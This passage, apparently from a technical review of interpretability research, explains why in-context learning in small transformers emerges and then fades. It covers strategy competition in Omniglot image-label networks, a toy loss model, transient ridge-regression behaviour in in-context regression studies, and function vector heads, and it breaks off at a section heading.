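ICL appeared first and controlled the network's answers for a while. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences (roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps), the network had both ICL and CIWL, and the flip test shows which prevailed when they disagreed. Flip-test accuracy peaked early, fell past 50% when the two were about equally strong, and ended at zero, while accuracy on the CIWL test rose to 98.7%. Different random starting weights changed the timing of these curves but not their shape.

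The network acquired almost no pure memory. Even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy on the IWL test was only 0.08%, ten times the guessing rate. To isolate what memory there was, Singh and colleagues ablated all the attention heads, leaving only the direct path from the query's embedding to the output scores. The network then chose the right label in 62.5% of the CIWL prompts, so this path stored a weak association between the query and its label. Removing the direct path instead lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, so CIWL depends almost entirely on the heads.

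The training data probably explain why the network stops at a hybrid. Every training prompt contains the right label, so the network only has to recognize which of two labels goes with the query, rather than recall the right one from all 12,800.

The second-layer heads do this with what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if label 23 occurred earlier and the current drawing shows X, predict 23". At the query, each head attends to the label that the query's character had in training, regardless of which drawing now precedes that label, and copies it to the output. To check that the attention causes the answer, the researchers switched on one second-layer head at a time and manually set how its attention was split between the two labels. The more attention the correct label received, the more often the network predicted that label.

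These heads never attend perfectly, and on average each puts about 80% of its attention on the right label. Eight small heads have to store 12,800 associations. The heads look alike on average but differ a good deal on individual prompts. Sharpening one head's attention improved its answers when it was the only active head, but often made the whole network worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the associations in overlapping form and are tightly coupled, though they call the evidence preliminary.

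### One layer changes and the other stays

While the network uses ICL, it has the standard induction circuit, in which previous-token heads in the first layer copy each drawing to the position of its label.

During the switch, the first-layer heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead. The label position then holds only information derived from the label. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads learn to translate each label into a typical vector for its character, so that the position of label 23 comes to resemble a drawing of the character with that label. The second-layer heads can then keep finding the label position that resembles the query and copying its label.

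In the flip prompt "X 24, Y 23, query X", the network's answer depends on the type of first-layer head. With previous-token heads, the position of label 24 holds information about the preceding drawing of X, so the second layer attends there and the network answers 24. With self-attending heads, the position of label 23 holds information about X, the class usually paired with that label, so the network answers 23. The answers differ because the first layer supplies the same second layer with different information.

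The translation step is a hypothesis that the researchers could not verify directly, because the storage overlaps and because a head's internal vectors can be rotated without changing what the head does. The evidence for a stable second layer is stronger, and comes from swapping parts between checkpoints of the same run without retraining.

In one experiment they replaced the second layer and output matrix of every checkpoint with those from the end of training. After an initial flat stretch, the patched networks behaved like the originals throughout training, including the period when ICL dominated. The final second layer, which by then served CIWL, could still run ICL when combined with an early first layer. In the other experiment they kept the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint and combined them with the second layer from each later checkpoint. The network continued to behave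 as it had at the earlier checkpoint. The first layer therefore determines which strategy the network uses, and changes in the second layer have almost no effect once the second layer has formed.

These swaps address the question of descent more directly than any of the earlier cases, because they show that a head's late weights can still do what the head did early in training. A search for induction heads based only on behavior would have missed this. Singh and colleagues tracked how much more attention each second-layer head gave to the label that ICL would choose than to the other label. This difference rose during the ICL phase and later changed sign, so the heads no longer behaved like induction heads.

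### Two layers where one would do

The finished network depends heavily on its first layer because the second layer uses that layer's output. Cutting the first layer's direct path to the network's output lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 98.5%, so the layer contributes almost nothing directly. Singh and colleagues measured how the second layer depends on the first by removing the first layer's output from one of the second layer's three inputs at a time, leaving the other two unchanged.

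| First-layer output removed from the second layer's | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| nothing (intact network) | 98.7% |
| queries | 95.4% |
| values | 59.3% |
| keys | 57.5% |

Without the first layer's contribution to keys or values, the network does little better than guessing between two labels. The keys here hold the translated labels. The query needs little from the first layer because the drawing is already at the query position.

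A transformer with a single attention layer, trained on the same data, learned CIWL just as well but never developed ICL, which needs two layers. The fully trained two-layer network therefore depends on a connection between layers that its task doesn't require. An induction circuit needs that same connection, so it looks like it was left over from the ICL phase.

To test whether CIWL needs ICL to come first, the researchers trained a network on the standard data while preventing its first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. ICL never appeared, but CIWL emerged on nearly the same schedule as usual, so CIWL can form without ICL.

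The connection between the layers could still be left over from the ICL phase, even though the strategy is not. The network without an ICL phase may have ended with the same two-layer version of CIWL, or with a simpler one that hardly uses the first layer. The paper reports the key, value and query ablations only for the standard network. Repeating them on the network that never had ICL would show whether training builds this connection anyway when a second layer is available.

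Networks trained only on CIWL data provide a partial answer. In these sequences the right label is in the prompt but stands next to the wrong drawing, so ICL can't solve them. Yet the networks' second layer was suitable for ICL between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. So at least the ability to match a label position with the query and copy the label can form in a network that has never used ICL. The result is weaker evidence about the connection between layers. Attention heads read from the residual stream, so a newly trained first layer could learn to write into whatever part of the stream the second layer already reads, even if the old first layer had never used it.

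### What relearning speed can show

If a network that has lost an ability relearns it much faster than a new network learns it, part of the old mechanism has probably survived. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test with "ICL-only" data, in which labels were consistent within each sequence but randomly reassigned for every new one, so there was nothing to memorize across sequences.

A new network learned this task slowly, and its loss stayed for a long time near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a network that gives each of the two labels in the prompt a probability of one half. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, an earlier paper by Singh and colleagues, explains such plateaus by dividing the induction circuit into five computations. The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it. The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right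 parts of the residual stream, matches the query with the key, and copies the value to the output. These computations form three interacting groups, and the loss hardly falls until all of them work together.

Singh and colleagues then fixed the second layer and the output matrix at weights taken from other runs, and trained only the embedding and the first layer on the ICL-only data.

| Source of the fixed second layer | Learning ICL |
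|---|---|
| none, all weights trained from scratch | long plateau |
| end of the standard run, after ICL had faded | fast |
| CIWL-only run, before about 10 million sequences | does not learn |
| CIWL-only run, about 10 to 32 million sequences | learns |
| CIWL-only run, after about 32 million sequences | does not learn |

ICL emerged quickly with the final second layer of the standard run, because that layer already performed the last three of the five computations. The second layers from the middle of the CIWL-only run also made ICL learnable, although those networks had never used it, so the quick emergence alone doesn't show that the standard run's layer is a trace of the ICL phase. Fast learning shows that a component suits the task, but to conclude that it is left over from an earlier use, a researcher also has to compare it with the same component in a network that never had that use.

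Late in the CIWL-only run, the second layer no longer supported ICL, whereas the standard run's final second layer did. This difference complicates the comparison. Singh and colleagues attribute the loss to specialization on data that allow only CIWL. In the standard data, a label always appears next to a drawing of its own character, so reading the neighboring drawing continues to help, and this may have kept the second layer more general. Or the second layer may have kept a form it acquired during the ICL phase, which would be a real effect of training history.

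Testing the network that learned from standard data without an ICL phase could distinguish between these two explanations. If its final second layer also speeds up the learning of ICL, the data are enough to keep that layer suitable. If it doesn't, the earlier use of ICL left something in the network that affects what it can learn later.

### Why in-context learning comes first and does not return

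ICL emerges fairly quickly on the standard data, where the network could use CIWL instead, but very slowly, after a long plateau, on data where ICL is the only solution. Singh and colleagues explain this by cooperation between the two strategies. CIWL also needs a second layer that matches and copies, so training on data that permit CIWL helps build the layer that ICL needs. ICL starts to work first because its first layer only has to move each drawing one place forward, which is simpler than storing something about every label, as CIWL's first layer must.

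To test whether ICL can return, the researchers took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the standard data, which permit both strategies. ICL appeared, dominated for a time and faded when training resumed from early checkpoints, but it never emerged from later ones, in which CIWL had fully formed. As in Nguyen and Reddy's small network, a fully formed competing strategy probably leaves too little error to drive the learning of ICL.

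The same race explains why varied data favor ICL. With 1,600 classes and five drawings of each, ICL did not emerge, and Singh and colleagues suggest this was because CIWL formed too quickly. With 1,600 classes and 20 drawings of each, ICL appeared briefly, but it dominated the answers only when there were more classes.

The researchers also considered whether ICL appears only because the random starting weights lie close to an ICL solution. In the main run, first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 supplied the previous-token attention, and ablating them at checkpoints near the peak of ICL reduced it to chance. When the researchers retrained from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off throughout, ICL emerged slightly later and faded somewhat more slowly. Other heads had taken over the role, so a lucky start in those three can't explain why ICL emerged.

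Singh and colleagues call the effect of CIWL on ICL "backwards hysteresis" because a strategy that dominates late in training affects one that dominates early. CIWL can affect ICL without acting backward in time because it is already developing slowly while ICL takes over.

The timing complicates the cooperation account. In the standard run, ICL was near its peak after about 3 million sequences, but the CIWL-only run took about 10 million to produce a usable second layer. The early ICL therefore can't have relied on a second layer that CIWL had built on its own. More likely, both strategies push the shared layer in the same direction on the standard data, so it forms sooner than it would under either strategy alone. This would still be cooperation, but the experiments with fixed layers don't measure it directly.

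*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains changes in strategy by a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. In the Omniglot task, this trade-off would favor ICL early, because one matching rule serves all 12,800 classes, and CIWL late, once storing the associations lowers the loss enough to justify the added complexity. The trade-off is consistent with this order even if the two strategies share no parts. However, it doesn't obviously explain why ICL is harder to learn when CIWL is unavailable, whereas the experiments with fixed second layers do.

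### A toy loss with two mechanisms

To check that shared parts, competition and unequal speeds are enough to produce the rise and fall of ICL, Singh and colleagues reduced the network to four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Gradient descent adjusts them towards fixed targets, which the formula marks with stars:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\times\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

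The tensor product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ is the array of all products of one entry from each vector, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of an array's squared entries. The products represent a circuit that works only when all its parts do. The earlier paper on induction heads also uses products this way, and its model corresponds to a single mechanism here.

The vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ form Mechanism 1, which represents ICL, and $d$, $b$ and $c$ form Mechanism 2, which represents CIWL. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two uses of the first layer. The first part of the loss multiplies the errors of the two mechanisms, so either one can reduce it. The last term penalizes the network for using the first layer in both ways at once. Mechanism 1 can never remove the constant error $\mu_1$, so Mechanism 2 is better in the long run.

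In the main simulation, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 20 entries each, $d$ has 160, and $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1. The length of $d$ makes Mechanism 2 slower, because the loss divides each squared error by the number of entries. Other things being equal, each entry of $d$ therefore receives about an eighth of the gradient that an entry of $a$ does.

Once $b$ and $c$ are correct, a simplification shows why Mechanism 1 can't last. Suppose that $a$ has reached a fraction $s$ of its target and $d$ a fraction $r$. With entries of average squared size 1, the loss becomes approximately

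$$L(s,r) = \left((1-s)^2 + \mu_1\right)(1-r)^2 + \alpha\,s^2 r^2$$

At $s=1$ and $r=0$, Mechanism 1 is complete and the loss is 0.1, which comes entirely from $\mu_1$. The loss can still fall if $d$ grows. With $s$ held at 1, the best value of $r$ is one half, which lowers the loss to 0.05. At that value, the loss multiplies the error of Mechanism 1 by $(1-r)^2 = 1/4$, and the penalty for having both mechanisms has grown, so the best value of $s$ drops to about 0.91. A smaller $s$ raises the best value of $r$, and the two keep moving until $s$ is 0, $r$ is 1 and the loss is 0. Gradient descent changes all the vectors at once, but the same feedback drives it.

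If $\mu_1$ is zero, Mechanism 1 alone brings the loss to zero. Developing $d$ then cannot reduce the loss further, and the competition term pushes $d$ back to zero. In the simulations without $\mu_1$, the faster mechanism outcompeted the other and persisted.

In the simulation, Mechanism 2 also became slightly worse around iteration 5,000, when Mechanism 1 was almost complete, before it improved for good. Nobody had built this in on purpose. When the researchers went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL test, they found a similar dip in progress. They suspect that competition causes it but don't claim to understand it fully. The general pattern was the same across 12 random starts, although in some of them the vectors never left the initial plateau during the simulation.

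The toy model shows that these ingredients are sufficient, but not why a transformer would have them, because the researchers set $\mu_1$ and the competition term by hand. A real first layer has eight heads, so some could in principle keep attending to the previous token while others attend to the current one, and the toy loss doesn't explain what prevents this.

### Making in-context learning last

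The toy model suggests that removing ICL's long-run disadvantage could preserve it, because ICL is learned faster. Singh and colleagues looked for this disadvantage in the differences between drawings. CIWL links a query to a label that is always the same, whereas ICL has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character each time. They changed the training data so that the prompt contained the exact drawing used as the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was as hard to learn as before.

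With this change ICL persisted, and accuracy on the flip test converged to 100%, meaning the network followed the prompt whenever it conflicted with memory. The change also worked in the larger 12-layer networks of the earlier Omniglot studies, when all three drawings of the query's character in the prompt were exact copies of the query. ICL fades much more slowly in those networks. By the end of the comparison run it had visibly declined but not disappeared, while the run with exact copies showed no sign of decline.

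The result favors the prediction-error explanation of fading. It also helps reconcile the Omniglot networks with Nguyen and Reddy's model, where the prompt always contained an exact copy of the query and ICL persisted without a penalty on the weights.

The outcome also depended on other features of the small network's design. Two-layer networks without MLP blocks developed ICL only with learned position embeddings (trainable vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence). The two standard alternatives that the researchers tried didn't work, possibly because they make previous-token heads harder to learn. Networks with MLP blocks behaved much as before when trained on the usual 20 drawings per class, but with only five, ICL faded and later came back. Singh and colleagues found it difficult to say which strategy the networks with MLP blocks would finally settle on, so they restricted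 their main analysis to networks without them.

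## Ridge regression as a passing stage in in-context regression

In the image-label networks, researchers inferred a network's strategy from which of two labels it predicted. Regression allows a finer comparison because the network outputs a number, and exact formulas exist for the best general answer and for the best answer specialized to the training data. Researchers can measure how far the network's outputs are from the answers each formula gives at every checkpoint.

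### The task and its two ideal solutions

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each prompt has a hidden rule, a vector $t$ of $D$ numbers, and contains pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = t\cdot x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For every pair, the network has to predict $y$ from $x$ and the pairs before it. The training prompts used only $M$ different rules, which were drawn from a Gaussian distribution and then kept fixed. The inputs and the noise are new in every prompt, so a network can memorize the rules but not the prompts.

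Ridge regression is the best predictor if the rule could be any vector from the Gaussian distribution. It estimates the rule by fitting the earlier pairs while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

$$\hat t_{ridge} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $Y$ lists the earlier outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the rule must be one of the $M$ training rules $t_1,\dots,t_M$, the best predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE). It averages the training rules and gives more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs well:

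$$\hat t_{dMMSE} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\; t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_j \left(y_j - t_m\cdot x_j\right)^2$$

Both predictors multiply their estimate by the new $x$ to get the answer.

Suppose inputs have one dimension, the two training rules are $+1$ and $-1$, the noise variance is 0.125, and the prompt contains one example, $x=1$ and $y=0.5$. Ridge estimates the rule as $0.5/1.125$, or 0.44. For dMMSE, the rule $+1$ has an error of 0.5 on the example and a weight of $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. The rule $-1$ has an error of 1.5 and a weight of $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001. The dMMSE estimate is the weighted average of the two rules, 0.999.

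If the prompt came from the training rule $+1$, dMMSE is almost exactly right and ridge is far off, but if it came from a new rule of 0.5, ridge is close and dMMSE is wrong. More examples don't help dMMSE in the second case. After ten copies of the same example, ridge estimates 0.49, while dMMSE puts even more weight on 1.

For any finite $M$, dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss. As $M$ grows, the training rules cover the space more densely, dMMSE and ridge become more alike, and the advantage of dMMSE shrinks. The training loss alone does not favor ridge at any point.

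### Towards ridge and away again

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on rules of eight numbers, with prompts of up to 16 pairs. When trained on up to about 64 rules, the network matched dMMSE and did badly on new rules. With more rules it moved towards ridge, even though this left its training loss higher than necessary. Training on more prompts made the network less like ridge below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more like ridge above it.

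They then followed smaller, four-layer networks through training. The threshold for these networks lay between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Below it, a network's distance to ridge first shrank, then grew as the network approached dMMSE.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, named this reversal "forgetting". With 128 to 2,048 rules, their networks' loss on new rules fell to the level of ridge and then rose, ending between those of ridge and dMMSE. They suggested that a preference for simple solutions could explain forgetting, and contrasted it with grokking, where networks learn the general solution last.

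The most detailed study is by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained 24 copies of a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, all from the same starting weights. Of these, 23 each had a different value of $M$, from 1 to 32,768, and one had an unlimited supply of rules. Each copy trained for 150,000 steps on 1,024 prompts per step.

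| Number of rules | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | goes straight to dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | improves a little on new rules, then goes to dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | nears ridge, then turns to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | nears ridge, then settles between the two |
| 362 to 32,768, and unlimited | goes to ridge and stays there |

Their threshold is much lower than that of Raventós and colleagues, but their networks had fewer, wider layers and their data had half the noise variance, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

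The ridge stage comes early in training. Loss on new rules was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, step 9,200 with 64 rules and step 14,700 with 128. Saving a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps would have missed the low point with 16 rules. Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, so the model can move away from ridge regression without it.

### Comparing 24 training runs

Carroll and colleagues plotted all 24 runs together using joint trajectory principal component analysis (PCA) to see how the number of rules changes the course of training.

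1. They chose 512 prompts based on one rule that every training set contained. Each network had therefore trained on that rule.
2. They recorded a network's 16 predictions for each prompt, which describes the network at one checkpoint by 8,192 numbers. They did this for 2,203 checkpoints of each run.
3. They pooled the checkpoints of all the runs and applied PCA, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.
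4. They drew each run as a curve in the plane of the first two directions, and marked where ridge and the dMMSE formula for each $M$ would fall.

The first direction roughly follows training progress. The second matches the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although the analysis included neither formula. With few rules, the curves run directly to dMMSE. As the number of rules increases, the curves bend further towards ridge before reaching dMMSE, and above the threshold they end at ridge.

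These two directions explain 27.5% of the variance, so the plot leaves out almost three quarters of the variation between checkpoints. It does show that the choice between a general and a specialized solution is one of the main ways the networks differ. But two networks that are close together in the plane may still give quite different predictions, so a curve that passes near the ridge point is not enough to show that the network computes ridge regression. To test that, Carroll and colleagues measured the distance between the network's predictions and each formula's without reducing them to two directions.

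The bends need independent support too, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, PCA on a purely random walk also produces smooth curves with turning points. They trust the turn because it coincides with the lowest loss on new rules. The PCA plot also changed noticeably when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints instead of including many from early training. The main evidence for a ridge stage is therefore the loss curves and the direct distances, which the PCA usefully summarizes.

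Carroll and colleagues also found that the second direction depends most on the predictions for the third, fourth and fifth pairs in a prompt. A rule has eight unknown numbers, so a few noisy pairs can't determine it, and the prediction depends heavily on assumptions about which rules are possible. Later in the prompt, the examples outweigh these assumptions and the two formulas give similar predictions.

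### A trade between accuracy and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the ridge stage by a trade-off that shifts during training. They take it from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of statistical models in which many different weight settings can give the same function. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After $n$ samples, the probability of the region around a solution depends on its free energy, which is approximately

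$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $L$ is the solution's average loss per sample and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures its complexity. The region with the lower free energy is more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only in proportion to $\log n$, so a simple but less accurate solution can be more probable when $n$ is small and become less probable as $n$ grows.

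For example, using hypothetical numbers, suppose the complex solution's LLC is 50 higher and its loss is 0.01 lower.

| Samples | Advantage from lower loss ($0.01\,n$) | Cost of complexity ($50 \log n$) | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | tie |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | complex |

The complex solution is favored over the simpler one after about 54,500 samples. If its loss were only 0.001 lower than the simpler solution's, it would need about 671,000 samples, more than twelve times as many.

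Ridge is a simpler solution to the regression task than dMMSE, except when there are very few rules. In that case, Carroll and colleagues expected dMMSE to be both simpler and more accurate, so a network would learn it directly. With more rules, dMMSE has to store more and its accuracy advantage shrinks, so ridge should dominate for longer. With very many rules, training should end before the network switches to dMMSE.

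### Measuring complexity

To test this explanation, Carroll and colleagues estimated the losses and LLCs. As expected, the gap in loss between the two formulas shrank as the number of rules grew.

The LLC is a property of a network's weights, so it can't be computed for a formula. Carroll and colleagues estimated it for the fully trained networks, treating those with few rules as examples of dMMSE and those with many rules as examples of ridge. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, they let the weights wander at random while a force pulled them towards low loss and back towards $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the way, multiplied by a constant:

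$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\left(\text{average loss near } w^* - \text{loss at } w^*\right)$$

The constant $n\beta$, which the researchers set to 30, also controls how strongly the weights are drawn to low loss. If the loss curves upward like a bowl in $d$ directions, the estimate is about $d/2$, however steep the bowl. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss add nothing. The LLC therefore reflects how many parameters the solution uses.

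For networks that ended at dMMSE, the LLC rose with the number of rules and passed that of ridge at about the number where the temporary ridge stage began to appear. Networks trained on many rules had LLCs close to that of the network trained on unlimited rules. Both results agree with the explanation.

The agreement is only qualitative, though. A network that stores more rules should be more complex, but the LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may implement dMMSE incompletely. The explanation also relies on fully trained networks with few rules to represent dMMSE, and the LLC estimates were least reliable for these networks, where the random walks had not yet settled.

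The researchers also tracked the LLC during training. In some runs with an intermediate number of rules, it jumped around when the network moved away from ridge, as expected if a complex solution were replacing a simple one. In runs with somewhat more rules, the jump was weaker or missing. The LLC of all the networks declined later in training, which may have hidden a jump.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

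One objection is that these networks were trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference compares all possible weight settings at once, so a better solution gains probability wherever it lies. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting in small steps, so it can move a network from the ridge solution to dMMSE only if the loss slopes downward in that direction, however much better dMMSE would be.

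Carroll and colleagues accept this and use the formula only for qualitative predictions. They note that earlier studies have found similar trade-offs in networks trained by gradient descent, including one by Chen and colleagues (2023) on small autoencoders. They add that in dynamical systems, the shape of the landscape around a resting point influences the paths that pass near it. They propose that loss and complexity govern gradient training through a principle not yet worked out, which they call "dynamic internal model selection". The experiments are compatible with this proposal, but they don't show that complexity causes the ridge stage, because nobody varied the complexity of one solution while keeping its loss fixed.

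The comparison with Bayesian inference breaks down at the threshold. By the free energy formula, dMMSE should eventually win for any finite number of rules, yet the networks with 362 or more rules stayed at ridge. Carroll and colleagues considered four possible reasons:

- The network may be too small to implement dMMSE well enough for so many rules. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which supports this a little. But 362 rules consist of only 2,896 numbers, so merely storing them should be easy for a network with 2.65 million weights.
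- Training may have been too short. But with 362 to 724 rules, loss on new rules was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, which left more than 100,000 steps for the network to turn to dMMSE.
- The networks may lose their ability to change. In similar networks, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found that many internal weights collapsed to zero at about the stage when the LLC declines.
- Gradient training may simply differ from Bayesian inference here.

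They reached no firm conclusion. The formula also doesn't directly cover grokking, in which a network moves to a simpler solution with the same loss. To explain grokking, the theory would need smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

### Predicting the winner from behavior

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of competition without using the LLC. The paper compares two-layer transformers, trained on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, with four algorithms. Two of the algorithms retrieve the training chains that best match the prompt, and the other two infer the chain's statistics from the prompt alone. Each type has one version that counts single symbols and one that counts pairs.

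When trained on an intermediate number of chains, the networks began with retrieval, switched to inference and slowly returned to retrieval. Park and colleagues fitted each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four algorithms, using only sequences from the training chains. The fitted weights also predicted the networks' performance on new chains, including its later decline. In their account, retrieval eventually replaces inference because it fits the training chains better, but it develops slowly, so inference takes over first.

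Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off between loss and complexity into a formula that predicts a network's actual outputs. They treat the network as a mixture of a memorizing predictor, which for regression is dMMSE, and a generalizing one, which is ridge. The log-odds in favor of the memorizing predictor after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

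Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the networks. When $\eta$ is zero, the two predictors have equal weight in the output.

The complexity penalty is fixed in this formula, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' version it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. In both versions the advantage from lower loss grows faster than the penalty, so the simpler predictor is favored first. Compression can also measure the complexity of the ideal predictors themselves, while the LLC applies only to networks that have settled on one of them.

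Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the formula also predicted the outputs for other combinations. For regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the outputs. This is better evidence for a trade-off than the trends in the LLC, since a quantitative prediction can fail in more ways. But it is still evidence about behavior, and the size of a compressed program may be a poor guide to what is complex for a transformer, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge.

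The studies measure the timing of the switch in different ways, so their results can look contradictory. Raventós and colleagues found that the step at which the network was closest to ridge grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of rules, $M$, delayed it by less than 40%. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 128 delayed the lowest loss on new rules by a factor of 5.7. Wurgaft and colleagues used a simpler setup, in which the network estimates the mix of colored balls in an urn. They measured when the network is halfway between the two predictors and found that this time grows faster than the number of tasks. More tasks may therefore delay the start of the switch only moderately while making the switch itself much slower, though the different setups may also explain part of the discrepancy.

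Studies disagree about the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above it, further training only brings a network closer to ridge. Extending the training of their smaller networks from 500,000 to 2 million steps did not move the threshold. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards the memorizing predictor even with many tasks, which suggests that the threshold is only the point beyond which the drift takes longer than the experiment. Their formula allows the drift to take practically forever when the two predictors are nearly identical. With 362 to 724 rules, Carroll and colleagues recorded low points in the loss on new rules, followed by slightly higher loss. This would fit a slow drift, but random fluctuation could produce the same pattern.

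The studies agree more closely that larger networks memorize more readily, at least up to a point. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, making the small networks wider or deeper raised the threshold, while weight decay lowered it. In the Markov-chain task, networks four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference appeared. In the image-label networks, by contrast, a wider residual stream helped in-context learning last longer.

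### Ridge inside the final network

None of these studies looked for remains of the ridge solution inside a network that had switched to dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues set aside the question of mechanism, Panwar and colleagues treated their transformers as black boxes, and Carroll and colleagues left the internal analysis to future work. The studies show only that the network's overall predictions were close to ridge earlier in training.

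Park and colleagues came closest to such an analysis in the Markov-chain task. They could reconstruct the training chains from the MLP neurons after the network returned to retrieval, but not while it was using inference. This preliminary evidence suggests that the network stores the chains in a readable form only when it uses them. It doesn't show what happened to the inference mechanism.

The two regression formulas suggest where to look. Expanding the squares in $E_m$ gives

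$$E_m = Y^\top Y - 2\,t_m^\top\left(X^\top Y\right) + t_m^\top\left(X^\top X\right)t_m$$

The first term is the same for every rule and cancels out of the average, so dMMSE, like ridge, needs only $X^\top Y$ and $X^\top X$ from the prompt. A network that computed these quantities for ridge could keep that part and replace only the step that turns them into an estimate. Its early layers would then be reused components, like the second-layer heads in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Trained networks may not compute these quantities explicitly, because both formulas can be evaluated in other ways.

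Swapping layers between checkpoints, which revealed the shared heads in the image-label network, would also work here. In the run with 128 rules, a researcher could combine the early layer from step 14,700 with the late layer from the end of the run and see whether the predictions follow ridge, dMMSE or neither. Carroll and colleagues' runs suit this test because they had no weight decay to erase remains of the ridge solution, although a later collapse of weights could have removed them.

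Raventós and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much changes. They followed a straight line between the final weights of two separate networks, one trained on fewer than 8,192 rules and one on unlimited rules, and the training loss rose steeply along the way. There was no such barrier between networks trained on many rules and the unlimited network. The specialized networks therefore end up in a different region of weight space from the general ones. They could still share a working part with the general networks, so the barrier doesn't rule out reuse.

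The runs with the fewest rules show that a network can reach dMMSE without a ridge stage, but not whether the ridge stage matters when there are 128 rules. If a network trained on 128 rules were kept from learning ridge first, it might reach a different version of dMMSE or take longer to get there.

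## Induction heads that become function vector heads

A language model given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can answer "Cairo", although that word isn't in the prompt. This is few-shot learning, in which the model infers a task from a few examples and applies it to a new case. An induction head can't produce this answer, because it copies a token that has already occurred. Function vector (FV) heads can help, because they carry a summary of the task from the examples to the position where the model answers. The second-layer heads in the two-layer image-label network kept their function while the layer below them changed, but some heads in language models seem to start as induction heads and become FV heads.

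### Heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found FV heads by moving their outputs from one prompt to another.

1. For a task $t$, such as giving a word's opposite, they collected few-shot prompts that the model answered correctly. They averaged each head's output at the last token, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$ for head $a$.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task.
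3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The heads with the highest scores, averaged over many tasks, are the FV heads. The sum of their average outputs on one task is that task's function vector. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads and added the vector about a third of the way through the network, on prompts with no examples. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so the vector probably triggers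 a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer.

The usual induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence, but not whether the head copies that token. The FV score measures the effect of the head's output. The ten GPT-J heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but not all of them attended this way on other repeated text.

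### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

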